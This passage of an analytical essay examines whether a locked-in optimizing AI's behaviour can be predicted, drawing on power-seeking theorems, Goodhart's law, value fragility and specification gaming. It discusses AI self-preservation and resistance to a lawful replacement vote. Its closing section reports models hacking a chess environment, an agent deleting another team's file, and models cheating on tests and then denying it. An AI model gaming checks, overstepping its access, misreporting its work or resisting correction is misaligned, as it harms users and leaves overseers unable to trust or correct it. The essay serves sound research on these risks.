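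Turner and colleagues' main results rest on symmetry rather than on that particular way of choosing rewards. Suppose an agent cares only about its average reward in the long run and can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among the four states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so in the other 18 the agent does better by avoiding it. If there were a thousand states to settle in, shutdown would be best in only one case in a thousand. In general, when one choice leads to more long-run options than another and the environment has the right symmetries, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favor the choice with more options as favor the other. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favor staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

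Turner and colleagues assumed perfectly optimal agents, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended their result to a wide range of other decision procedures, including any whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes. A larger gap is that the earlier paper's theorems concern only keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Its claim that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others is a conjecture.

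### The dispute over convergence

Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that an agent may have no good reason to pursue something it would find useful. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but Gallow isn't likely to try to become one, because Gallow has better uses for the time it would take. Whether an AI should pursue resources likewise depends on what the pursuit would require, how likely it is to succeed and what else the AI could do.

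To test the thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are random, and asks which choices she would tend to make. Gallow finds three biases: Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires, and to prefer options that may lead to further choices. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. The three biases can also be weak. In one example with three options, Sia has about a 38% probability of choosing the one that leaves least to chance and a 29% probability of choosing the one that leaves most.

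A preference for further choices can conflict with survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so random desires tend to favor it. Examples like this depend partly on Gallow's assumption that Sia may have desires about her own acts, such as a taste for roulette. Someone who knows that an AI cares only about total happiness can rule that taste out.

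In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) adds that pursuing some power is very different from pursuing enough to disempower humanity permanently. He hopes to be paid every month but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He thinks the theorems don't show that an AI would lack similar scruples.

He also objects to the way they count options. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states. The AI counts sheep there and can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Either the engineers have found an easy way to make AIs harmless, or a sensible AI would see that the Dreamland states are all much alike and treat them like shutdown. In the second case, the number of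 states is a poor guide to what the AI would do. This seems a serious objection to using the theorems to predict behavior, since the person building the model decides how finely to divide the world into states.

Thorstad's other main objection is that the rearranged values may not be likely. For example, he would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. We can describe someone with the reverse preference, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. Turner and colleagues had acknowledged that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, so not all rearrangements are equally likely in practice.

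In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to Gallow and earlier work by Thorstad with a more general definition of power. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over final outcomes. Tarsney considers agents that maximize expected utility and whose goals are random but not completely indifferent. If one option offers every lottery that another does and some more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the option extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually fits this pattern, because a dead agent can't affect anything, while a living one could produce roughly the same result by doing nothing.

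Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to do. His proof compares two kinds of control and shows that which one an agent prefers depends on its goals. Suppose an agent facing four possible outcomes can either eliminate one, leaving the others with a chance of 1/3 each, or raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that assigns a utility of 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth does better by eliminating the fourth, for an expected utility of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that assigns 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest does better by raising that outcome's chance, for an expected utility of 1/2 rather than 1/3.

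Tarsney thinks convergence is most predictive for agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An expected-utility maximizer can do no better than that, whatever outcomes it prefers, but it might still be deterred by having to give up too much to gain power or by an aversion to power itself. An AI that has already locked in its control is close to this case. Tarsney discusses gaining such power rather than keeping it, but the same reasoning suggests that the AI would be reluctant to give it up.

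Other philosophers question the argument's premises. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that it needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Their conclusion would matter a great deal for predicting whether lock-in will happen, but it matters less here because the optimizer's values are already fixed.

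Much of this dispute is about agents whose goals we don't know. A forecaster who knows U can check directly whether U would rise if the AI had more resources or survived longer, and whether the AI values anything that would restrain it. The answers differ for the happiness maximizer and the constitution enforcer.

### Predictions for the two examples

The happiness maximizer has none of Thorstad's scruples, because it values only happiness. We can predict that it would defend itself and its control against anyone who would use the world's resources to produce less happiness. If it counts happiness equally wherever and whenever it occurs, we can also predict that it would expand into space. Another star's energy could support more happy minds, so the AI has reason to go there as long as the trip adds more happiness than the same effort would at home. It would stop only when it ran out of worthwhile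 resources. By contrast, Gallow imagines an AI that has no reason to hoard anything, because its only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible.

We can also set a minimum for total happiness by estimating how much the best feasible plan we can describe would produce. We can't infer from this how far the AI will exceed the minimum, because total happiness has no natural end point like the driver's airport. We also can't infer whether the happy minds will be human, whether they will know one another, or what they will be happy about. The naive forecast of many healthy people enjoying their lives is one way to score well, but the AI's competence gives us no reason to expect that outcome in particular.

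We can predict that serious violations will be rare under the constitution enforcer, at least where the text is clear and the AI can prevent them. The AI would also protect itself and keep enough resources to deal with threats, since it could not enforce the constitution if it were destroyed. But the constitution might limit how it does this. If citizens could replace the enforcer by a two-thirds vote, a faithful enforcer would have to accept the result. An AI that valued maximum compliance over the whole future, and expected its replacement to be less strict, might instead use any means the text allowed to stop the vote from passing. To predict which it would do, we would need to know exactly how it ranks a lawful surrender of power against future violations.

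Expansion is also much less certain for the enforcer. More territory might make it safer, but settlers many light-years away would be harder to police, and full compliance on one planet might satisfy its values completely. We could expect elections on schedule if the constitution clearly requires them, but we couldn't predict who would win or what kind of beings would be voting.

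## Testing a description of values against extreme optimization

Knowing that the happiness maximizer will reach a very high score doesn't tell a forecaster which high-scoring world it will choose. In ordinary life, where people are happy, they also tend to be healthy, free and on good terms with their neighbors. Strong optimization can break that pattern, so the forecaster can't assume that the chosen world will have these other features. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. People now usually take Goodhart's law to mean that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

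### Where the mistake lies

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization destroys the statistical relationship between an optimizer's intended goal and its proxy for that goal. An AI that pursues its true values suffers no such effect by its own lights, because it isn't using U as a stand-in for anything. If the happiness maximizer fills space with tiny blissful minds, it has what it wanted. (It could still mislead itself by choosing between plans on a rough estimate of U, but it would then have every reason to improve the estimate.)

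The forecaster can misdescribe U, for example by assuming that it counts only human happiness, or can wrongly expect a world with an enormous U to have a high V, the forecaster's own measure of worth. In both cases the AI optimizes U while the forecaster expects something else to rise with it. The forecaster is then using U as a proxy for that other thing, which the AI does not do.

### Four ways a correlation can break

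Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart effects, which often occur together.

A regressional effect requires only that a proxy measure its goal imperfectly. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting the highest proxy scores also favors cases where the noise raised the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Taller people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest person in a country is very unlikely to be its best player. The tallest people hardly differ in height, so speed, coordination and practice determine which of them plays best. The top scorer on one measure may therefore not be the top scorer on another, even when the two are correlated across the whole population. A forecaster who knows how noisy a measure is can allow for this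 by discounting high scores.

Extremal effects are harder to anticipate, because they occur when optimization leads to conditions that nobody has observed. A curve may look like a straight line over the range someone measured and bend sharply outside it. Or the relationship itself may change, as when an instrument reads too low because the wind is stronger than it can handle. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation. All our evidence that happy people have friends, projects and good health comes from human brains in human societies, and computers built to hold as much pleasure as possible are far outside that range.

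In a causal effect, the optimizer's own action breaks the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who uses a wind-speed model to place windmills and forgets that many windmills together will slow the wind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which long answers tend to be good because informative answers run long. An AI that learns to favor length will then write longer answers that are no better. The constitution enforcer could mislead a forecaster in the same way. Countries with few constitutional violations tend to have a free press and independent judges, partly because journalists and judges expose violations. An AI that prevents violations with police robots doesn't need either, so a forecaster can expect a free press only if the constitution requires one.

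Adversarial effects involve another agent with its own aims. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding them. Before lock-in, an AI that knows how people will judge its values can similarly do well on their tests whatever it values. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicted no such effects in its experiments because the models of 2022 weren't capable enough, and warned that its findings might not hold for more capable models.

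### Why rare, large errors matter most

The harm from a mismatch between U and V depends on how large the mismatch becomes in the worlds the AI searches. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that if U and V use a common scale and never differ by more than ε for anything the AI could do, then an AI that maximizes U falls at most 2ε short of the best achievable V. Suppose the largest difference is 3 points and the best feasible world scores 90 on V. That world scores at least 87 on U, so the AI will choose a world that scores at least 87 on U and therefore at least 84 on V.

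The guarantee requires a limit on the error in every feasible world, including worlds that nobody has thought of. Tests can only show that the error is small in the cases people tried. Optimization may find cases where it is much larger, because a large error in the right direction helps give a world a high U.

An invented example shows how much the pattern of errors matters. Suppose that U = V + X for every world the AI could bring about, where X is an error unrelated to V. Let V follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of worlds have a V between −1 and 1. The error might follow the same bell curve, or it might be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than on a bell curve. For the heavy-tailed case, let X always be at least 1, and let the chance that it exceeds any larger number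 x be 1/x³. The table shows the average V of worlds with a given score.

| Score on U | Average V, bell-curve error | Average V, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

If the error follows a bell curve, a world that scores 10 probably has a V near 5 and an error near 5, which is about 70 billion times as likely as a V of 0 with an error of 10. If the error is heavy-tailed, a V of 0 with an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as the even split. In that case, a more powerful search improves V at first but eventually finds worlds that are hardly better than one picked at random.

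Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this for the average V of worlds whose U exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of V and its tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, this average approaches the average for all worlds as the threshold rises, so the gain in V from extreme optimization disappears. If the error is light-tailed enough and V has no upper limit, the average V grows without limit as the threshold rises.

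These results depend on whether V or the error has the heavier tail, so a heavy-tailed V can reverse the conclusion. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a case in which both follow power laws, a common type of heavy-tailed distribution. When V has the heavier tail, U becomes an excellent guide at the top of the ranking. Someone who believes that a few possible futures are vastly better than the rest therefore has some reason for optimism, unless the errors vary just as widely, which nobody can check by sampling possible futures.

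El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. If V has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, harm can begin early. They suggest that when U and V have a correlation of 0.9, choosing more selectively than the top half of the options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the threshold is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. If V and the error both follow bell curves, their formula implies that a correlation of 0.99 is good enough to select roughly one option in 50 billion. An AI choosing among all the worlds it could create might be even more selective.

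Light tails offer much less protection when the error depends on V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which U is exactly right for every world except unremarkable ones, where V is between −1 and 1. For those worlds U is right on average, but its errors vary more than V does. Even though these errors follow a bell curve, unremarkable worlds whose U is far too high fill the top of the ranking, and the average V there never rises above 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the errors have their heaviest tails where V is lowest, more optimization can even drive the average V down without limit, although U is right on average at every level of V.

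El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommendation algorithm whose users gradually come to like whatever it shows them. Their measure of success underestimated this drift but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. Out of 100,000 settings, the one with the highest measured success scored 986 on the true goal, while the best setting scored 56,539. They don't treat this as strong evidence about real systems, but it shows how an algorithm that changes its users can do badly on a goal that its measure seemed to track. An AI in control of civilization would change nearly everything it measured.

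### What happens to the things U omits

One reason U and V may diverge systematically is that the things they reward can compete for the same resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this. A world has a list of attributes, and a person wants more of each, but the AI's objective rewards only some of them. All the attributes use limited resources, and each has a minimum below which it can't fall.

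Their first theorem is that if the AI's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute that its objective omits is at its minimum there. Suppose one of these attributes were still above its minimum. The AI could reduce it slightly without affecting its score, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute that its objective rewards. This would raise the score, so the state couldn't have been final.

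Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender whose owner values four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The owner finds revenue easiest to measure and well-being hardest, so they ask the algorithm to maximize revenue and engagement. The total value of all four rises at first and then falls below its starting level. This happens whichever two the owner chooses.

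The first theorem leaves open whether the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that driving omitted attributes to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal", since a person might care so little about those attributes that the trade is worth it. Their second theorem identifies when the trade must eventually be ruinous. The condition concerns the set of all worlds that the available resources allow and that are worth at least a chosen amount to the person, ignoring the attributes' minimum values. This set must be compact, whatever the chosen amount. Roughly, this means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually either run out of resources or end up with a world worth less than that amount. The theorem shows that this condition holds exactly when optimizing any incomplete objective can push the person's utility below any given level, provided that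 some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 paper, argues that compactness is the wrong condition. The difficulty is easiest to see in Neth's example, which has only two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can fall below 0, and limited resources impose the constraint

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Suppose the true value is V = x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. The best world divides the 20 units of resources equally, so that 2^x = 2^y = 10 and x = y ≈ 3.32, for a total value of about 6.64. An AI that maximizes happiness alone (U = x) drives beauty to 0, which leaves 2^x = 19, so x and the total value are both about 4.25.

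Whether this counts as harm depends on the starting point. A world that starts at (3, 3), with a total value of 6, loses about 1.75, while one that starts at (2, 2), with a total of 4, gains about 0.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it isn't enough to show that optimizing an incomplete objective makes things worse than they are now. The minimum for beauty limits the damage. If beauty could fall to −10, the AI would lower it that far to gain 0.07 more happiness, and the total would be about −5.7.

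Neth also finds compactness too strong, because no V with a lower limit can satisfy it, and there might well be a limit to how bad things can get. If no world can be worse than some level, then every world that the resources allow is worth at least that much, and this set of worlds is unbounded because beauty can decrease without limit. As an example, Neth squeezes x + y into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function. The ranking of worlds and the AI's mistake stay the same, but compactness no longer holds.

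Neth proposes two conditions in its place:

- **Minimal Balance:** every feasible world that is best according to V has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. An AI that drives all omitted features to their minimum then can't reach the best world.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible world in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today's world. Optimizing the incomplete objective then eventually makes things worse than they are now.

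Neth's example satisfies Minimal Balance from either starting point but satisfies Actual Balance only from (3, 3). Both conditions also require less of V than compactness does, because neither requires an exact number for the worth of each world. To apply Minimal Balance, a forecaster needs to know only which worlds are best, and Actual Balance requires only a ranking.

Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. That seems right for someone who thinks a life without freedom or love, however pleasant, would be worse than an ordinary one. It is much less clear for someone who compares the present world with one that has trillions of times as much happiness. Such a person might accept the loss of beauty, as in the case that starts from (2, 2). This disagreement is about V, so the mathematics can't settle it.

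### Using the theorem to make predictions

The theorem about omitted features is usually read as a warning, but forecasters can also use it to make predictions. If they know that U doesn't reward something, and that the optimizer could increase U by using its resources elsewhere, they can expect it to shrink to its minimum. Under the happiness maximizer, forests, cathedrals and human bodies would last only as long as they produced at least as much happiness as anything else the AI could make from the same matter and energy. We can predict this without knowing what the AI would build instead.

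A forecaster can therefore know V(w\*) even when U and V differ. In Neth's example, the AI places no value on beauty and the forecaster values it as much as happiness, yet the forecaster can calculate that the final world will be worth about 4.25. The calculation requires a complete list of what matters, the minimum for each item and the exact resources each one requires. A forecaster of the real future has none of this information, but might still know enough about an omitted feature to lower an estimate of V(w\*).

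The prediction also depends on the model's assumptions that every feature uses resources and that none helps to produce another. In reality, a happiness maximizer would keep a lot of scientific knowledge that it didn't value for its own sake, because it would need that knowledge to make minds happy. The model also assumes that the AI always gains from having more of whatever it values, which is true of total happiness but may not be true of compliance with a constitution. And the theorem describes where optimization ends up but not how long it takes, so a forecaster couldn't use it to predict whether the cathedrals would disappear within a century or last for most of a million years.

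### What simple models may be unable to show

These models are simple enough to analyze because they omit most of the world, which limits what we can learn from them about the most extreme outcomes. Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, for example, is the hypothesis that pursuing virtually any specified goal to the extreme would cause human extinction. We can't test this hypothesis with a model unless some of the model's states represent extinction.

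Chess has no such states. A superintelligent chess player might endanger humanity by manipulating its opponent or breaking into other computers, but those aren't chess moves, so an analysis of the game would never reveal the danger. Researchers could add a square labeled "extinction" to a simple grid and study whether an agent steps on it, but they would have to choose how close the square is to the agent's goal, and their results would mostly reflect that choice.

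An informative model would need to let extinction arise, or fail to arise, as a side effect of ordinary goals. It would have to represent people, the things they need to survive and the many ways an agent could interfere with them. Such a model would probably be too complicated for anyone to prove much about. If so, the lack of a proof that extreme optimization is deadly is only weak evidence that it is safe, and a theorem about two features and a budget is only weak evidence that it is deadly. That informative models are too complicated is a conjecture, supported by examples of models that fail, and someone might yet find one that is realistic enough to be informative and simple enough to prove things about.

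### Is value fragile?

Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, meaning that getting one part of it wrong could lose nearly all of it. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith quotes his prediction that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless its goals come in reliable detail from human morality. In each of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI's values leave out one thing that people care about. An AI that had no aversion to boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. An AI that didn't value contact with reality might put everyone into machines that simulate a good life. An AI that ignored consciousness might build a thriving civilization in which nobody felt anything.

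Carlsmith reconstructs the general argument as a case of extremal Goodhart. Two utility functions, one right and one slightly wrong, may agree closely on the options people usually consider, but a superintelligence searches a vastly larger space, where they no longer agree. A maximal score on the wrong function then gives no information about the score on the right one, so we should expect the outcome to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter and energy, which is worth almost nothing.

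Kwa and colleagues' catastrophic case has the same structure, since selecting for an extreme U leaves the average V unchanged. Their theorem shows that anyone making the argument would have to show that the errors are heavy-tailed enough to swamp V. It also shows that how good the outcome is depends heavily on which worlds we average over, since the average arrangement of atoms is worthless but the average plan that a well-meaning government might consider could be quite good.

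Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight, because someone would have to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. He also cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific kinds of small difference. Removing all concern for consciousness is arguably not a small change. An AI that weighted friendship 2% too heavily might still produce a future we would consider wonderful.

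Carlsmith's main worry is that the argument may prove too much. It applies however small the difference between two sets of values is, so it should apply between humans as well. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition or simulated lives, which by Yudkowsky's account would destroy all value. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness minus suffering, and negative utilitarians, who want only to minimize suffering, agree about most everyday choices. With complete control of the universe, the classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss and the negative utilitarians would leave it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree slightly about which experience is the most pleasant, and each might regard the other's ideal universe as a waste.

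Someone could accept this conclusion and trust nobody's values but their own. Or they could argue that humans would come to agree if they thought for long enough, which Carlsmith calls a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He expects that many people, given such power, would produce something far better than a universe of paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal. If he is right, some differences in values don't ruin the outcome even under extreme optimization, and we would need to know which ones. For a forecaster, the size of a difference between U and V is a poor guide to how bad the outcome would be by V's standards. That depends on whether U gives real weight to each thing that is essential under V, and on how narrow a range of futures is good under V (V may be a "fussy" moral view, on which very few futures come close to the best).

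In his later essay on human-like motivations, Carlsmith grants that optimizing slightly wrong values very hard would produce a nearly worthless world, at least if the values concern long-term outcomes and give no significant weight to something exactly right. He thinks imperfect AIs can still be safe if their main motivation is to refuse certain kinds of action, since they can be wrong about many things and still refuse when it matters. His claim is about AIs that follow human instructions, which the optimizer in a lock-in scenario may not do. It still applies to an enforcer that won't break the constitution itself, rather than one that arranges the whole future to minimize violations.

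### Optimizers that stop short of the extremes

These arguments all assume that the AI searches for the highest U it can find, but some optimizers might not. An AI might accept the first plan that is good enough, or its values might reach a point at which nothing more could improve the world. *Embedded Agency* notes that typical outputs avoid extremal effects, which appear only when an agent optimizes too hard. In the invented example with heavy-tailed errors, an AI that settled for a score of 4 would produce an average V of 1.4, while one that required a score of 100 would produce an average V near zero.

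Designers have to know when to stop optimizing to benefit from stopping early. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimization that doesn't depend on finding it. They also think a strong Goodhart effect is plausibly the default, but their evidence for this is weaker, since it rests mostly on the fact that nobody has shown the errors to be of a harmless kind. This lack of proof justifies caution when building an AI, but a forecaster can't use it to predict what an AI already in control will do.

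One might instead tell the AI to stay close to familiar behavior. AI companies do something like this when they train language models on human feedback. They reward answers that people are likely to approve of and penalize the model for departing from its earlier behavior, measuring the difference between the two probability distributions with KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty offers no guarantee if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A model can then give vastly overrated answers so rarely that its behavior hardly changes, yet often enough to receive an enormous average reward, while its answers are on average no better than before. The rewards from two openly available models they tested looked mostly light-tailed, so the theorem may describe a risk for future systems more than a problem with those two.

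Neth discusses another kind of restraint, "chill optimization", in which people let an AI pursue the best proxy they have, watch whether things are actually getting better, and switch the AI off when they aren't. This requires someone who can recognize a decline in V, perhaps long after its cause, and an AI that will accept being switched off. After lock-in, there may be nobody left with the authority to switch the AI off. An AI designed to monitor V and restrain itself would need a reliable measure of V, but if its designers had one, they could have given the AI V to pursue instead of a proxy.

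An optimizer with satiable values has no reason to keep optimizing once they are satisfied. Suppose the AI in Neth's example wants happiness of at least 3 and cares about nothing beyond that. It might choose the best world, worth 6.64, or a world with happiness of exactly 3 and no beauty, worth only 3. The happiness maximizer would always produce a world worth 4.25. The satiable AI could therefore produce a better or worse world than the maximizer, and it is harder to predict because its values don't determine how much beauty will survive. A forecaster would also need to know how the AI chooses among worlds that satisfy it equally, such as whether it leaves things alone or does whatever is easiest.

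The constitution enforcer may be insatiable, even though it can't do better than perfect compliance. If it can't be certain of perfect compliance, it may always want to make it a little more likely. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that nobody will ever overthrow the constitution, and another thousand surveillance satellites might raise this to 99.91%. An enforcer that maximized its chance of success would build the satellites and keep converting resources into security until the constitution forbade it or the gain reached zero. The theorem about omitted features would then apply to anything the drafters forgot to protect that competed with security for resources.

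## Strategies and constraints the forecaster cannot list

Suppose the forecaster has described U correctly and no longer treats it as a proxy for anything else. They could still be badly wrong about the future, because the optimizer chooses from the feasible set F, and nobody knows exactly what F contains. It may include worlds the forecaster has never imagined. An undiscovered limit or another powerful agent may also rule out worlds the forecaster assumes are possible.

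### Options outside the forecaster's imagination

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds, and so can't sharply predict what it can and can't do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. For a beginner, the best chess program is uncontainable on the board but easy to contain in the wider world, because the beginner knows it won't reach out and knock the pieces over.

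An agent less competent than people overall might still be uncontainable if it searches a part of a rich domain that people find hard to think about. People can contain even a superior intelligence at tic-tac-toe, because they already play it perfectly, but only while it can't act outside the game. In Yudkowsky's example, a tic-tac-toe program uses its transistors as a radio, escapes onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. Every game runs on some computer in the real world, so a forecaster has to know where a domain ends as well as what can happen inside it.

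Yudkowsky calls an agent strongly uncontainable when it can win with strategies that we wouldn't recognize as good even if we saw them in advance. Someone in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house could understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces, but they wouldn't recognize a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution because they didn't know the facts that explain how it works.

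Asking many clever people for strategies and compiling a long list may not be enough to predict what the optimizer will do. If its best plan depends on undiscovered facts, those people might have already listed the plan but wrongly rejected it as unworkable.

### How one more option changes the forecast

An invented example with three possible worlds shows the effect of a single omission. In world A, healthy people live on many planets. In world B, far more people live long and varied lives inside efficient computers. In world C, the same computers run tiny minds that each experience one blissful moment. The happiness maximizer assigns worlds A, B and C a U of 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000. The forecaster, who cares about more than happiness, assigns them a V of 10, 800 and 1.

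| Worlds in F | World the AI chooses | Its U | Its V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 10 |
| A and B | B | 1,000 | 800 |
| A, B and C | C | 1,000,000 | 1 |

U is the same function in every row. Adding options to F can never lower the highest available U, so a forecaster who knew only about world A and predicted "a U of at least 10" would be right in all three cases. Adding options can raise or lower V, which goes from 10 to 800 and then to 1. A fourth option could give it any value.

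A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake and include an option the AI doesn't have. If nobody can build hardware that runs the tiny minds, C is not in F and the AI chooses B. This engineering fact, which is not part of U or V, raises the value of the future from 1 to 800.

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* names the first kind of mistake. Someone proposes a goal U because the options that seem to maximize it are good, but an option they didn't imagine has a higher U and is less good. At a conference in 2009, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that the best and most moral utility function for an AI was its gain in compressing sensory data over time. He expected such an AI to do science, which finds simple laws behind complicated observations, and to make art. According to *Unforeseen maximum*, Yudkowsky replied that it would instead build devices that encrypt very regular streams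 of 1s and 0s and then reveal the key. An encrypted stream looks random, so the AI can't compress it until it has the key. It can then describe the whole stream in a few lines. The gain is almost the full length of the stream, and the AI can repeat this as fast as it can build the devices.

Schmidhuber knew U exactly, since he had written it. *Unforeseen maximum* suggests that he missed the encryption strategy because people look for options that are normal and attractive as well as high-scoring. If so, the options in F that a forecaster fails to list will tend to be stranger and less appealing than the listed ones, and the average V of the listed options will be too optimistic. This conjecture about psychology rests on a few anecdotes, and someone who spends their career imagining disasters might well have the opposite bias.

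### Extremes, loopholes and prohibitions

A forecaster can sometimes say roughly where in F the unlisted option will lie. Yudkowsky argues in *Edge instantiation* that for most goals people might write down, the best solution is at an extreme edge of what is possible. The AI researcher Bill Hibbard once suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky answered that such an AI would fill the reachable universe with microscopic smiley faces, because making each face as small as possible allows the most faces. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push every unconstrained feature to an extreme.

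The forecaster can use this observation, like the theorem about omitted features, to make a prediction. We should expect the happiness maximizer to use about as little matter and energy per unit of happiness as physics allows, whatever kind of minds it creates.

Bostrom's term "perverse instantiation", from *Superintelligence*, covers any case in which an AI satisfies its goal in a way that violates its designers' intentions. In his example, an AI told to make people smile paralyzes their facial muscles into permanent grins. Yudkowsky classes edge instantiation as a special case of the unforeseen maximum, which he classes as a special case of perverse instantiation. The outcome is perverse relative to the designers' intentions, which a forecaster doesn't have to share. Someone who knows that U counts only smiles shouldn't be surprised that people's feelings play no part in the outcome, but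 may still be surprised by the method.

Forbidding the bad options one at a time doesn't make the rest predictable, because removing the top option leaves the next-highest one, which may be just as strange. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is told to fill a cauldron with four buckets of water and floods the whole workplace. Its owner then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The AI stays within the limit by building a small helper, which builds more machines that flood the workplace again.

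A constitution consists largely of prohibitions and requirements written with certain options in mind. Suppose one clause forbids the constitution enforcer to search homes without a warrant. An enforcer that followed only the literal text might build all new homes out of glass so that it could see inside without searching them. A forecaster who read the constitution and ruled out every forbidden world would have no reason to expect the best remaining one to look ordinary. An enforcer that also cared about the drafters' intentions would probably not build glass homes.

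### Evidence from current AI systems

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that learning machines might develop "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) opens with this quotation. Researchers now call it specification gaming when a system satisfies an objective as written but in a way its authors didn't intend, or reward hacking when the objective is a score or an automated check.

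*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, told language models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess engine they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o3 never won by normal play, but it hacked the environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted hacks in 36% of 123 runs. Yudkowsky's beginner could trust the chess program not to upset the board because the program could act only through chess moves. These models also had access to the computer's files, and o3's edits to the board file were much like upsetting the board.

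Newer systems vary widely in how often they cheat at ordinary tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, reports each agent's average cheating rate over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) shows that these rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. The estimates are imprecise (Claude Opus 5.5's measured rate is 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%), but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large for imprecision to explain.

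GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models, so these results don't support a simple rule that more capable systems game their objectives more. They suggest that training makes a large difference. But a cheating rate measures how often a model uses a strategy that the people instructing it didn't intend. A forecaster of F needs to know how often it finds a strategy that nobody had thought of, which even a perfectly honest system could do constantly.

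Tests are also better at catching the kinds of cheating that their designers expect. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants loopholes in coding tasks so that software can reliably detect when a model uses one. The benchmark also tests whether warnings prevent "unknown unknown" exploits, which the warnings don't describe, but the researchers planted these exploits and so already knew about them. Asking models whether they cheated is no substitute for detecting it. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them wouldn't admit it.

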